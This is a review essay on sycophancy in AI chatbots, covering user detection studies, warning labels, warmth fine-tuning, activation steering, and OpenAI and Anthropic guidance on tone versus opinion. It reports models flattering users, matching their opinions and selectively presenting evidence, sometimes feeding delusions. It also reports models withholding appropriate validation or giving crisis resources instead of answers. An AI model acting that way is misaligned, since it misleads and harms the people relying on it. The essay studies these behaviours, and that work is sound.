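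These readers had an easier task than users of most real chatbots, which fall somewhere between the two. The scale also measures agreement regardless of whether the user was right. If a user says that a virus causes flu and the chatbot agrees without question, the chatbot will score high on uncritical agreement. The results therefore show that readers notice agreement, but not that they can tell why a chatbot agreed.

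Readers who saw more obsequiousness in a chatbot trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), but ratings of uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02). People may be more wary of flattery than of plain agreement.

### Whether observers notice more than users

People may be less likely to notice opinion matching when the chatbot is endorsing their own ideas. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students who were new to machine learning debug two faulty models, one with a chatbot that went along with their mistaken ideas and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The researchers designed the two chatbots to be similar in tone. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one.

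Afterwards, the researchers asked the students what differences they had noticed, if any. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot simply validating their ideas. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve had noticed none. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, but rated the corrective one higher for offering alternative ideas.

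Knowing about sycophancy hardly seemed to help students notice it. Twelve students described everyday chatbots contradicting themselves to agree with the user. Four of them had noticed the sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve. One student said that agreement made them sceptical of a chatbot's answers, and that they would rather it were rude. Yet this student saw no difference between the two chatbots, and blamed their poor results with the sycophantic one on having asked uninformed questions.

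The students did worse than the readers, but the comparison isn't fair because the readers were given statements about agreement and flattery, while the students got an open question after a difficult task. The readers' sycophantic chatbot also flattered, which makes it easier to spot. A proper comparison would have the user and an outsider rate the same conversation on the same scale. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* suggests that users may notice less because it seems appropriate to them for a chatbot to agree with a view they find sensible. If so, an outsider who shares the user's view should miss nearly as much as the user, and an outsider who opposes it should notice the most.

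### Approval is not detection

How much people like a chatbot is a poor guide to what they have noticed about it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a default with no special instructions, one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. In the NLP Survey benchmark, a user states a view and the model picks one of two answers, so a neutral model would side with the user about 50% of the time. The accuracy-first version sided with the user 54.8% of the time, the default 71.7%, and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%.

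Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one version, including whether a four-day week should become standard. Another 198 people used one version to get feedback on emails they had written. In the policy discussions, people rated the accuracy-first version about 0.5 to 0.8 points lower on five-point scales than each of the others for respect and satisfaction. They also trusted it less than the default. They did not rate the default significantly differently from either sycophantic version. In the email study, the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

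Making the default more sycophantic therefore did not detectably increase approval, while the accuracy-first instructions reduced it. But those instructions also called for brevity and no unnecessary praise, whereas the instructions for the sycophantic versions called for warmth. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked the model's manner rather than its disagreement.

Judging from the researchers' other benchmarks, validation may have mattered more to users than whether the model took everyone's side. When given each side's account of the same quarrel, the default version told both sides that they weren't at fault in 25% of cases, much closer to the accuracy-first version (19%) than to the strongly sycophantic one (63%). But it validated users in 78% of its replies to personal posts and statements, closer to the strongly sycophantic version (94%) than to the accuracy-first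 one (50%). Users' ratings divided the versions into the same groups as the validation rates did, though four versions are too few to establish a pattern.

Naveed and Fain do not establish whether users noticed the chatbot matching their opinions. They did not ask users whether the chatbot had agreed with them. They did ask whether it had treated several perspectives fairly and whether it had encouraged users to consider other views, but the paper gives no results for either question. Each person used only one version of the chatbot, so no one could compare versions directly. Users gave the default and strongly sycophantic versions similar ratings, but they may not have noticed how agreeable their chatbot was, or they may have noticed and not minded.

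Users may also have had little to notice. The versions differed most when a simulated user kept pressing a false claim. Under that pressure, the default version ended with the right answer 60% of the time and the strongly sycophantic version 9% of the time. Few people would press a chatbot like that in a short chat about the four-day week.

### Why agreement looks like accuracy

Users can find it hard to tell that a chatbot's agreement depends on their views, because most of the evidence is in conversations they never see. The reversal test needs replies to people with opposite views, and a user normally sees replies to only one side. In the high-street example, supporters of closure could read their own conversations carefully and still have no reason to suspect chatbot A, the more sycophantic one, more than chatbot B.

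Human flatterers are easier to catch because other people are often around. A colleague might hear someone agree with the boss in one meeting and with the boss's rival in the next. Du and colleagues list observers' access to the interaction as one of the differences between human and AI sycophancy. People usually talk to chatbots alone, so nobody else can point out the inconsistency.

The more confident users are in an opinion, the harder it is for them to recognise opinion matching from a chatbot's agreement. Suppose a user is 90% sure of something and thinks it equally likely that a chatbot is always right or that it always agrees. The user would expect an accurate chatbot to agree 90% of the time, so one agreement should raise their suspicion that it always agrees only from 50% to 53%. Ten agreements, on separate questions about which the user was equally sure, would raise it only to 74%.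 For a user guessing between two answers, a single agreement would raise it to 67%. People who are sure of a mistaken view therefore get the least evidence of sycophancy from a chatbot's agreement, although they most need to detect it.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) contrasts sycophancy with hallucination, in which a chatbot introduces falsehoods. A sycophantic reply instead reinforces what the user already believes, so it is less likely to seem odd to them.

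A chatbot that disagrees can look inaccurate for the same reason. One student in Bo and colleagues' study wrongly believed that a model wasn't overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data too closely). When the corrective chatbot said that it was, the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable, still believing that the chatbot had been wrong.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation which suggests that delusional spiraling can't be blamed entirely on users not thinking hard enough. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who changes her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants. She is trying to work out which of two claims is true. In each of 100 rounds, she says which one she favours and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. Sometimes it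 picks the evidence at random, and sometimes it picks or invents whatever best supports what she just said.

One version of this user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to infer how often. She became 99% sure of the false claim less often than an unsuspecting user did. But when 10% to 50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, she still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level the risk fell, because she could more easily tell that the chatbot was unreliable and disregarded its replies. A chatbot that reported only true evidence, selected to please her, misled her more than one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues think that selective reporting is harder to detect statistically than invention.

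The simulated user can detect sycophancy because she sometimes changes her mind and sees the chatbot change with her. As she grows surer, she changes her mind less often and has fewer chances to notice the sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues describe this ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist sycophancy. That holds for people who rely on one conversation, but a real user can also open a second chat and argue the other side.

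### How some users catch it

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, all from the second half of 2025. Some users looked for something to compare replies with, but many judged replies by flattering phrases, such as opening by calling a question "beautiful" or "perfect". This tests tone, so it would miss agreement expressed formally, and it could make people distrust a sound answer that included a compliment.

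Other users tested the chatbot on things they already knew. One user who was running a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that the chatbot endorsed those too. This is good evidence that the chatbot's approval doesn't depend on an idea's merit, but the test only works on subjects where the user can recognise a bad idea without the chatbot's help.

Users also asked other chatbots or older versions of ChatGPT the same question, or checked a book or a search engine. If Claude criticises a plan that ChatGPT praised, the user at least learns that not every chatbot praises the plan. But two chatbots could agree because both are sycophantic, or disagree because one made a mistake.

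The methods closest to the reversal test were reframing a question to see whether the answer changed to match, and writing as someone else. Guo and colleagues' work on uncertain models showed that answers can vary even when nobody has pushed for a change, so users who rely on a single reversal can draw the wrong conclusion. Asking each version several times, in new chats, would be better.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models were more sycophantic when users sounded more certain, and when they stated a belief in the first person ("I believe…") rather than the third. Someone who tests a chatbot with a mild "some people think…" might get a balanced answer and wrongly expect the same when they state their own convictions. A fairer test would state two opposing views, both in the first person and with equal conviction.

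Neutral wording is more useful for getting advice than for testing the chatbot. One Reddit user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of mentioning feeling ill after eating one and suspecting an allergy. The neutral question avoids hinting at the desired answer, but it also leaves out the symptom, which a good adviser would want to know.

Noshin and colleagues searched for posts using 73 terms related to sycophancy, so their sample probably includes few people who had never noticed it. The study shows how users can detect sycophancy, but not how many do, and nobody checked whether the posters were right about the replies they complained of. Users who noticed sycophancy didn't always object to it. By a rough estimate based on word lists, about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and a similar share expressed serious concern.

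### Whether warnings and training help

People may notice that a chatbot is sycophantic and still fail to discount what it says. According to Chandra and colleagues, chat transcripts from two widely reported cases of delusion show that both users came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, but became more delusional anyway.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning would help. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o, instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some people saw no label, while others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also said that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

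The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two sycophancy labels made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and be less likely to use it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither sycophancy label significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The researchers conclude that labels can change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

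The evidence for that gap is weaker than it seems. The sycophancy labels reduced people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity. The margins of error include a reduction of about 0.2 in the sense of being right, so Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't rule out an effect of 0.15, the threshold they had set in advance for calling an effect negligible. The result for repairing the relationship is firmer, at least for the most detailed label, which made almost no difference. It seems safer to conclude that the labels had at most small effects on both perceptions and judgement. Since every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, the experiment can't show what share of its influence a label removed.

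A general warning that the chatbot may agree with people who are wrong doesn't supply the missing comparison, because each user still has to decide whether they are one of those people. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. The labels also didn't significantly change how understood and cared for people felt, and those feelings may be part of how sycophancy works.

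In other circumstances, people can discount what a chatbot tells them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy. A short message warning that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. The warning gave people a reason to reject an argument they probably didn't want to hear, whereas heeding a sycophancy label means giving up support they enjoy. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. Discounting also isn't always an improvement, since these people were resisting a correction.

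Training can change what users ask, and therefore what the chatbot answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) gave 60 people with little chatbot experience tasks in which they ranked items for survival in an emergency. Each person ranked the items, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then made a final ranking. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Some then received general advice on writing prompts, while the others learned ways to counter sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

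After the sycophancy training, the chatbot was much less likely to repeat a user's wrong item at the same place in the ranking. The odds would have been about four times as high if the group had changed only as much as the one given general advice. But the chatbot included users' wrong items somewhere in its ranking about as often as before, and the final rankings were no more accurate. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may reuse items because they are already in the conversation, even if it has no tendency to please users. If so, training people to ask for criticism would not be enough, and they might do better to get the chatbot's ranking before revealing their own. Because both groups heard about sycophancy, the experiment doesn't show what awareness alone achieves.

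None of these trials showed users the reply that someone with the opposite view would have received. Developers could have the chatbot respond to the same facts twice, once for each side, and display both answers. The person with the flu would then see the chatbot call their doctor lazy for refusing antibiotics and call another doctor careless for prescribing them. Researchers could test whether seeing both answers makes people less confident when the answers conflict and leaves their confidence unchanged when the answers agree.

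## How style and opinion are connected in the model

A developer may want a chatbot that adopts its user's way of writing but not the user's opinions. Whether this is possible depends on how closely style and opinion are connected in the language model. A model might use a person's style to guess their opinions. Training that makes a model friendlier might also make it more agreeable. Tone and agreement might also overlap inside the model, so that changing one changes the other.

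### Guessing opinions from style and history

People who write differently often hold different opinions, and a language model learns these patterns from its training data. If the wording of a message suggests a young liberal author, the model may shift its answer toward what young liberals tend to say, much as people adjust their speech toward a stereotype of the person they are talking to.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how a real user's history affects models' answers. They had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, and each student made an average of 90 queries. They then gave several models new questions, with and without a student's history, and compared the answers.

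Some of the questions were requests for advice on ten quarrels, which the researchers adapted from Reddit posts where forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user was at fault. In one condition the model read the student's chats, and in another it read a memory profile (a summary of the student drawn from those chats) along with an instruction to personalise the answer.

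| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| **GPT 5.1** | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| **GPT 4.1 Mini** | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

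Other results are evidence against the idea that the models had learned what each student wanted to hear. Chats unrelated to the student, mostly about facts and writing tasks, also raised sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In the two models the researchers checked, sycophancy didn't depend significantly on how well the model could describe the student's personality. The large increases with memory profiles may come more from the instruction to personalise than from anything in the profile.

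Perspective mirroring means presenting a matter from the user's viewpoint without necessarily stating agreement. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. The students rated from 1 to 4 how close each explanation came to their own politics. Access to the conversation history alone made no significant difference to the ratings. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer than when it made no guess.

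This is what one would expect if models infer a user's views and then answer accordingly. But the students judged both the guesses and the explanations, which is a weakness because a student who readily sees themselves in a description would rate both highly. The regression, as the researchers describe it, doesn't control for that tendency. The histories also contained both the students' style and any opinions they had stated, so the experiment can't show that style alone would have been enough.

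In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 the same set of questions after each of 8,011 real chats between people and chatbots. Some questions concerned politically charged facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. The models' answers leaned more conservative after chats with older users, and more liberal after chats with women than after chats with men.

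In some subject areas, the models' answers differed significantly between male and female users, or between Black and white users, on more than half the questions. But the average shifts by gender and ethnicity were small, within about 0.1 in log-odds, which would move the probability of a given answer from 50% to at most about 52.5%.

These chats also differed in more than style. Many participants had been told to discuss their values or something controversial, and some may have mentioned their age or politics outright. If a user defends conservative views and the model then leans conservative, it is responding to a stated opinion and doesn't need to guess anything from the user's wording. The experiment therefore can't fully support the claim in the paper's title.

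Rewriting a question in another dialect comes closer to changing style alone. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) did this with African American English, using three models and three tasks, and tested whether the answers depended on the text's reading level and on the race the model inferred for the writer. Reading level mattered in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Inferred race mattered in three of the six combinations where its effect could be estimated. One model, OLMo-2, almost never inferred that the writer was Black, so its answers could hardly have depended on that inference.

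Style can therefore change a model's answer whether or not the model guesses anything about the person. But the tasks included healthcare and salary questions, where a different answer does not necessarily agree more with the user. Earlier results on dialect are also mixed. Kearney and colleagues cite one study in which models chose harsher sentences for defendants who tweeted in African American English, and another in which the dialect did not significantly change recommendations of universities or places to live.

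A user's emotional tone can also affect the reply. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment that added emotional sentences to requests for feedback. When the feedback was on arguments, requests with joyful sentences written by people got a more positive reply than neutral requests in 61% of comparisons, while those with insecure sentences did so in 37%. However, "more positive" covers tone as well as judgement, so a cheerful reply may contain all the same criticisms as a neutral one.

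Emotional language in a prompt can change a model's answers without making the model more agreeable. According to *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, adding emotional sentences to medical questions cut a small Llama model's accuracy from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes gave crisis-support resources instead of an answer. Yet similar additions made the same model agree with users' opinions slightly less often.

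### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether changing a model's manner affects what it says. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

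The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and about 12 when they also expressed an emotion. Among questions without a stated belief, sadness widened the gap most, to 11.9 points, while anger and happiness made no significant difference.

Most of the added error probably doesn't come from opinion matching. About two-thirds of the 11-point gap appeared even when users hadn't stated a belief for the model to agree with. However, some of the questions are built around popular misconceptions, so a model might treat the misconception as the user's view.

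Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold (direct, concise and unemotional) versions of the same replies, to check whether any kind of training would have reduced accuracy as much. Depending on the model and the type of question, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. Instructing the three models to be warm, without training them to be, also reduced accuracy, but less consistently.

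The warm models learned to be warm with everybody, rather than to match each user's style. The researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, along with empathy and informal wording, so some agreement may have entered the training data as part of the warm style. This could have happened even though they instructed GPT-4o to preserve the content and checked a sample of 50 messages.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, published in October 2026, disputes that warmth caused the loss of accuracy. The researchers trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source. As a control, which the earlier experiment lacked, they also trained a version on ChatGPT's original replies, with no change of tone. This version generally lost about as much accuracy as the warm one, and sometimes more. On maths problems,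 Llama's score fell by 14 points after training on the original replies but rose by 2 after training on the warm ones. On common misconceptions, both versions fell by 9 points.

The two results may be compatible, because the controls used different models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on their three larger models. Their smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, was the only one to lose general knowledge after warmth training. Small models may get worse when trained on almost any of these conversations, while larger ones get worse mainly because of the warmth. The original replies could also have been worse training material than the rewritten ones, because they came from versions of ChatGPT from 2023 or earlier.

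The newer experiment provides little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before any training, all three models already sided with the user on more than 93% of opinion questions, so that rate could hardly rise.

The paper also gives some evidence against training models to be uniformly warm. The researchers trained another version of each model to vary its tone by subject, for example firm when correcting a user and warm when giving emotional support. This version scored better than the uniformly warm one on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, in all six comparisons across three models and two sets of training data. With one of those sets, varying the tone also raised the share of opinion questions on which Llama didn't side with the user from 3.7% to 9.6%, though it still agreed about nine times in ten. Uniform warmth left that share unchanged.

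### Finding and changing a direction inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a behaviour such as sycophantic agreement. They collect some replies that show the behaviour and some that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

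direction = average with the behaviour − average without it

In a method called steering, they change the activations while the model is writing, adding a multiple of this direction to strengthen the behaviour or subtracting one to weaken it.

Suppose a model's activations contained only two numbers instead of thousands. If agreeing replies average (4, 1) and other replies average (1, 1), the direction for agreement is the difference, (3, 0). Adding it changes only the first number, so it does not affect warmth if the direction for warmth is (0, 2), but it moves the model partway toward warmth if that direction is (2, 2). Cosine similarity measures this overlap. It is 0 for the first pair and about 0.71 for the second, and would be 1 if the two directions were the same.

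In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues used this method to compare sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In the early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The early layers seem to encode only that the model is agreeing, while later layers also encode whether it would otherwise reject the claim. The direction for praise overlapped little with either kind of agreement in any layer.

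Steering confirmed that the behaviours could change separately. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 points across the layers, while the larger of the two side effects averaged 1 point. The behaviours separated less cleanly in a smaller Llama model, where steering praise changed its rate by 39 points and the larger side effect was 8 points. A developer could apparently use steering to reduce flattery without making a model much less likely to agree with a correct claim.

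However, praise is only a small part of tone. Vennemeyer and colleagues added it to their examples as separate phrases, such as "You are fantastic", and varied it independently of whether the user was right. This makes clean directions easier to find, but it also removes any connection between praise and agreement in ordinary conversation. They did not test mimicry or emotional validation, so whether style matching has its own direction remains unknown.

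Opinion matching may not have a single direction in the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving way on a fact with giving up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. The directions for these two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Google's Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. Using separate directions for facts and opinions reduced Llama's opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% using a combined direction. Stopping Llama from giving way on facts might therefore not stop it from adopting users' opinions.

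Researchers have applied the same subtraction to character traits, producing directions called persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated procedure that can find these vectors from a plain description of the trait. Developers can use them to monitor or suppress a trait, and can combine several. In principle, developers could add warmth and subtract sycophancy. But Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a general sycophancy direction can shift several sycophantic behaviours at once, so subtracting it could remove praise or other friendly behaviour along with the agreement.

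The most direct evidence that emotional tone affects opinion matching comes from *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026). The researchers found directions in the model for valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how intense it is. Steering toward higher arousal made the model agree with users' stated views more often on three sets of opinion questions, and steering toward lower arousal made it agree less often. Valence had less consistent effects. Higher arousal also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

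If copying an angry user's agitation raises arousal inside the model, mirroring tone could also make it agree more with the user. This is still a guess, because the researchers changed the activations directly, and a chatbot might be able to write "ugh" without any such change in its activations.

These findings are consistent if agreement and tone are separable but usually change together. Researchers can change one direction at a time when they have isolated it. Ordinary training is less precise because examples of warm writing often also contain validation, so a model trained on them may learn both.

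### Removing the agreement and keeping the style

The simplest way to reduce agreement is to instruct the model to put accuracy first. *FIGS* (2026) tested this instruction on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with 500 conversations. It reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven also became significantly more likely to withhold emotional validation when it was appropriate. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four models, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still increased such failures in two.

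A chatbot could become less sympathetic and still copy its user's slang, so this doesn't show that style matching would decrease too. To find out, researchers could run the factorial test before and after giving the instruction.

Training may allow finer control than a short instruction. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) combined empathy training with a less agreeable persona. The resulting models were warmer than the originals and safer than models given only ordinary warmth training. The paper's proposed explanation is that the directions for warmth and for compliance with unsafe requests overlap, so moving a model toward one moves it toward the other. But ordinary warmth training reduced this overlap in all four models and still made them less safe, so the overlap can't be the whole explanation.

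Another approach is to decide what to say before deciding how to say it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that details about a user's identity changed Llama 3.3 70B's answers, although its internal knowledge stayed much the same. The proposed system removes irrelevant identity details from the prompt and answers what is left. It then adapts the style to the user and checks that the content hasn't changed.

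A developer could extend this to opinions. Given the flu message, the system would first answer a plain question about whether antibiotics treat flu, then rewrite the answer in the user's casual style, producing something like the casual no. The complaint that the doctor "couldn't be bothered" is harder to handle, because the user's account is the only evidence of how the doctor behaved, and a system that removed it as opinion would have nothing left to assess.

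Restyling a finished answer carries some risk too. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's warm rewrites were also supposed to preserve the content, but models trained on them became less accurate. Restyling only the finished answer avoids that training, and the system can compare the two versions before the user sees either.

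## Whether matching tone is harmless and matching opinion is sycophancy

Someone who thinks that a chatbot may copy its user's tone but not their opinions could argue like this:

1. Only a claim can mislead people.
2. A style of writing makes no claim.
3. So a chatbot that matches its user's style misleads nobody and does no harm.
4. A verdict or a statement of fact does make a claim, and the user takes it as the chatbot's reading of the evidence.
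5. A chatbot that matches its user's opinion has changed its claim to please them.
6. So it deceives them about the evidence, which is sycophancy.

On this simple view, the casual no to the flu message is harmless and the formal yes is sycophantic, which are both sensible answers. But tone can suggest something without stating it, and a reply can do harm without misleading anyone. A chatbot can also come to agree with its user for reasons other than pleasing them.

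### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow to vary

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, comes close to the simple view that matching tone is harmless and matching opinion is sycophancy (OpenAI, 2025). Under it, the factual part of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. When users add their own opinion, the model may empathise with their reasons for holding it, but should not change its position solely to agree. A similar rule applies to the user's identity, so a proof should get the same mark whether the student is named Mike or Maria.

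*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic trains its Claude models on, lets Claude be more playful in casual conversations and more precise in technical ones, as long as its character and values stay the same. It compares this to the way people adjust their "style, language, or content" to the listener. The comparison goes further than the simple view that only matching tone is harmless, because including "content" lets some of what Claude says depend on the listener too.

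| | OpenAI's models | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| **Can vary unprompted** | Sympathy with the user's reasons, small talk about tastes | Tone, length, which true things to emphasise |
| **Can vary on request** | Arguing one side, framing things from the user's perspective | Swearing, very harsh feedback, one-sided essays without a disclaimer |
| **Should stay the same** | Facts, and the model's position if only the user's opinion differs | Character, values, honesty in what it sincerely asserts |
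| **Should not appear by default** | White lies, indiscriminate praise | Flattery, empty validation, deliberately vague answers |

Neither company fully accepts the simple view that matching tone is harmless and matching opinion is sycophancy. OpenAI marks one sample reply as a violation partly because it mirrors the user's emotion. Askell and colleagues say that someone can be deceived without a false claim, through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature (suggesting something false without saying it). The researchers whom Ye and colleagues surveyed came closer to the simple view. On average, they rated style mirroring as roughly neutral and giving up a correct answer as highly sycophantic.

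### When a matched tone does harm

Du and colleagues treat some tone mirroring as sycophancy in its own right. They define affective sycophancy as uncritically mirroring or reinforcing a user's emotional state, as when a chatbot escalates a user's indignation or affirms their despair. Someone who thinks matching tone is harmless can answer that the usual examples also contain claims, such as that a furious user is right to be so angry. In the sample reply that OpenAI faults for mirroring emotion, the model responds to a user's confession of romantic feelings by saying that it feels a special connection too and sees the user as nobody else could. These claims are unfounded, so someone who considers tone matching harmless would still object to the reply.

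This answer doesn't cover every case. Suppose a user writes at four in the morning, "i think ive cracked the stock market. like ACTUALLY cracked it!!!" and the chatbot replies, "WAIT. ok tell me everything right now!!!" The reply contains no opinion of the idea. But people who know about markets rarely get this excited about an idea they consider worthless, so the user may take the excitement as a sign that the idea is good.

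A chatbot that matches a user's anger can do harm even if it suggests nothing and the user comes to believe nothing false. For example, someone drafting a furious email to their sister may send it if every reply from the chatbot is as heated as their last message.

The evidence that this happens is mostly anecdotal. Du and colleagues mention an app developer who came to believe, after prolonged chatbot use, that they were living in an AI simulation. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that GPT-4o has been central to several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. These cases can't show what the tone contributed, because a chatbot that matched a user's excitement for weeks probably also endorsed the belief many times.

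Experiments don't settle the matter either. A friendly style had no detectable effect on people's conclusions about quarrels, but being friendly is very different from matching someone's anger. Steering a model toward higher emotional arousal made it agree more with users, so a heated tone might also make a model more likely to agree. A direct test would give angry people the same advice in either an angry or a calm tone, then ask them a day later what they had done.

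A chatbot can acknowledge a feeling without matching its intensity. When a user mentions being a little lonely, OpenAI wants the model to say that it is sorry and offer to talk or change the subject. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model says it wishes it could hold the user, because that reply treats the loneliness as more serious than the user did.

Vocabulary is another difficulty, because some words imply an opinion. In the high-street example, an opponent of closure might call it "the war on drivers" and a supporter "giving the street back to people". A chatbot that repeats either phrase while explaining the timetable matches the user's word choice, which normally counts as style, but it also accepts the user's description of what the council is doing. The same applies if it repeats the complaint that the doctor "couldn't be bothered".

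The simple view could still hold if loaded words count as opinion, which seems right. A reasonable check is whether people on the other side would object to the word. But then a chatbot can't safely copy all of a user's vocabulary, even though shared vocabulary is probably what makes a matching chatbot easier to follow.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to use neutral terms rather than politically loaded ones where possible. OpenAI tells its models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive subjects unless they are quoting someone or citing a source. But a user who writes "death tax" and gets an answer about "estate tax" may feel corrected, and on some subjects each side thinks the other's neutral term is loaded. Quoting the user's phrase once and then switching to a plain description, such as "closing the street to cars", may be the best compromise. There seem to be no experiments on whether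 users become surer of their views when a chatbot adopts their loaded words.

A chatbot could also match a user's tone to win an argument, though there is little evidence that this works in text. In McMahon's small experiment, the chatbot that matched people's language moved their opinions no further than the one that didn't. Askell and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for whether it would be acceptable if it did work. They consider it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that it expects would upset the person.

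By that standard the casual no is fine, since few people would mind learning that a chatbot wrote casually because they had. A sales chatbot that imitated a customer's dialect to sell them insurance would probably fail the standard, even if everything it wrote about the policy was true. Both chatbots adjust their wording in the same way, so the simple view doesn't distinguish between them. They differ in the purpose of the matching and in how the user would feel about it.

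### When a chatbot may side with its user

The claim that matching an opinion is always sycophantic has clearer exceptions, because a chatbot should change its answer when the user gives a good reason. If a chatbot has advised the person with the flu against antibiotics, and they add that they now have bacterial pneumonia, which can follow flu, it should now recommend them. The rule against changing position *solely* to agree allows this.

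Taste is another exception. OpenAI gives the example of a user who likes anchovy ice cream. The user can't be wrong about what they like, so a chatbot can chat happily with someone who loves the flavour or hates it. But it shouldn't claim to love the flavour too, because that would be a white lie.

The exception covers people's likes and dislikes, not facts about the things they like. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that lacks the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. The approved reply praises the poem and mentions the pattern, while a reply that only praises it counts as a violation. The exception also excludes politics, so if a user asks which president the model prefers, it may not answer that it likes whichever one the user likes.

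Users can also ask to hear their own side. OpenAI describes a user who gets increasingly frustrated during a long conversation and no longer wants to hear both sides. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. Askell and colleagues explain why replies like this needn't be dishonest. They call a persuasive essay written on request a performative assertion, because both parties know it doesn't directly express the writer's own view. Claude can likewise explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the framework is clear from the question.

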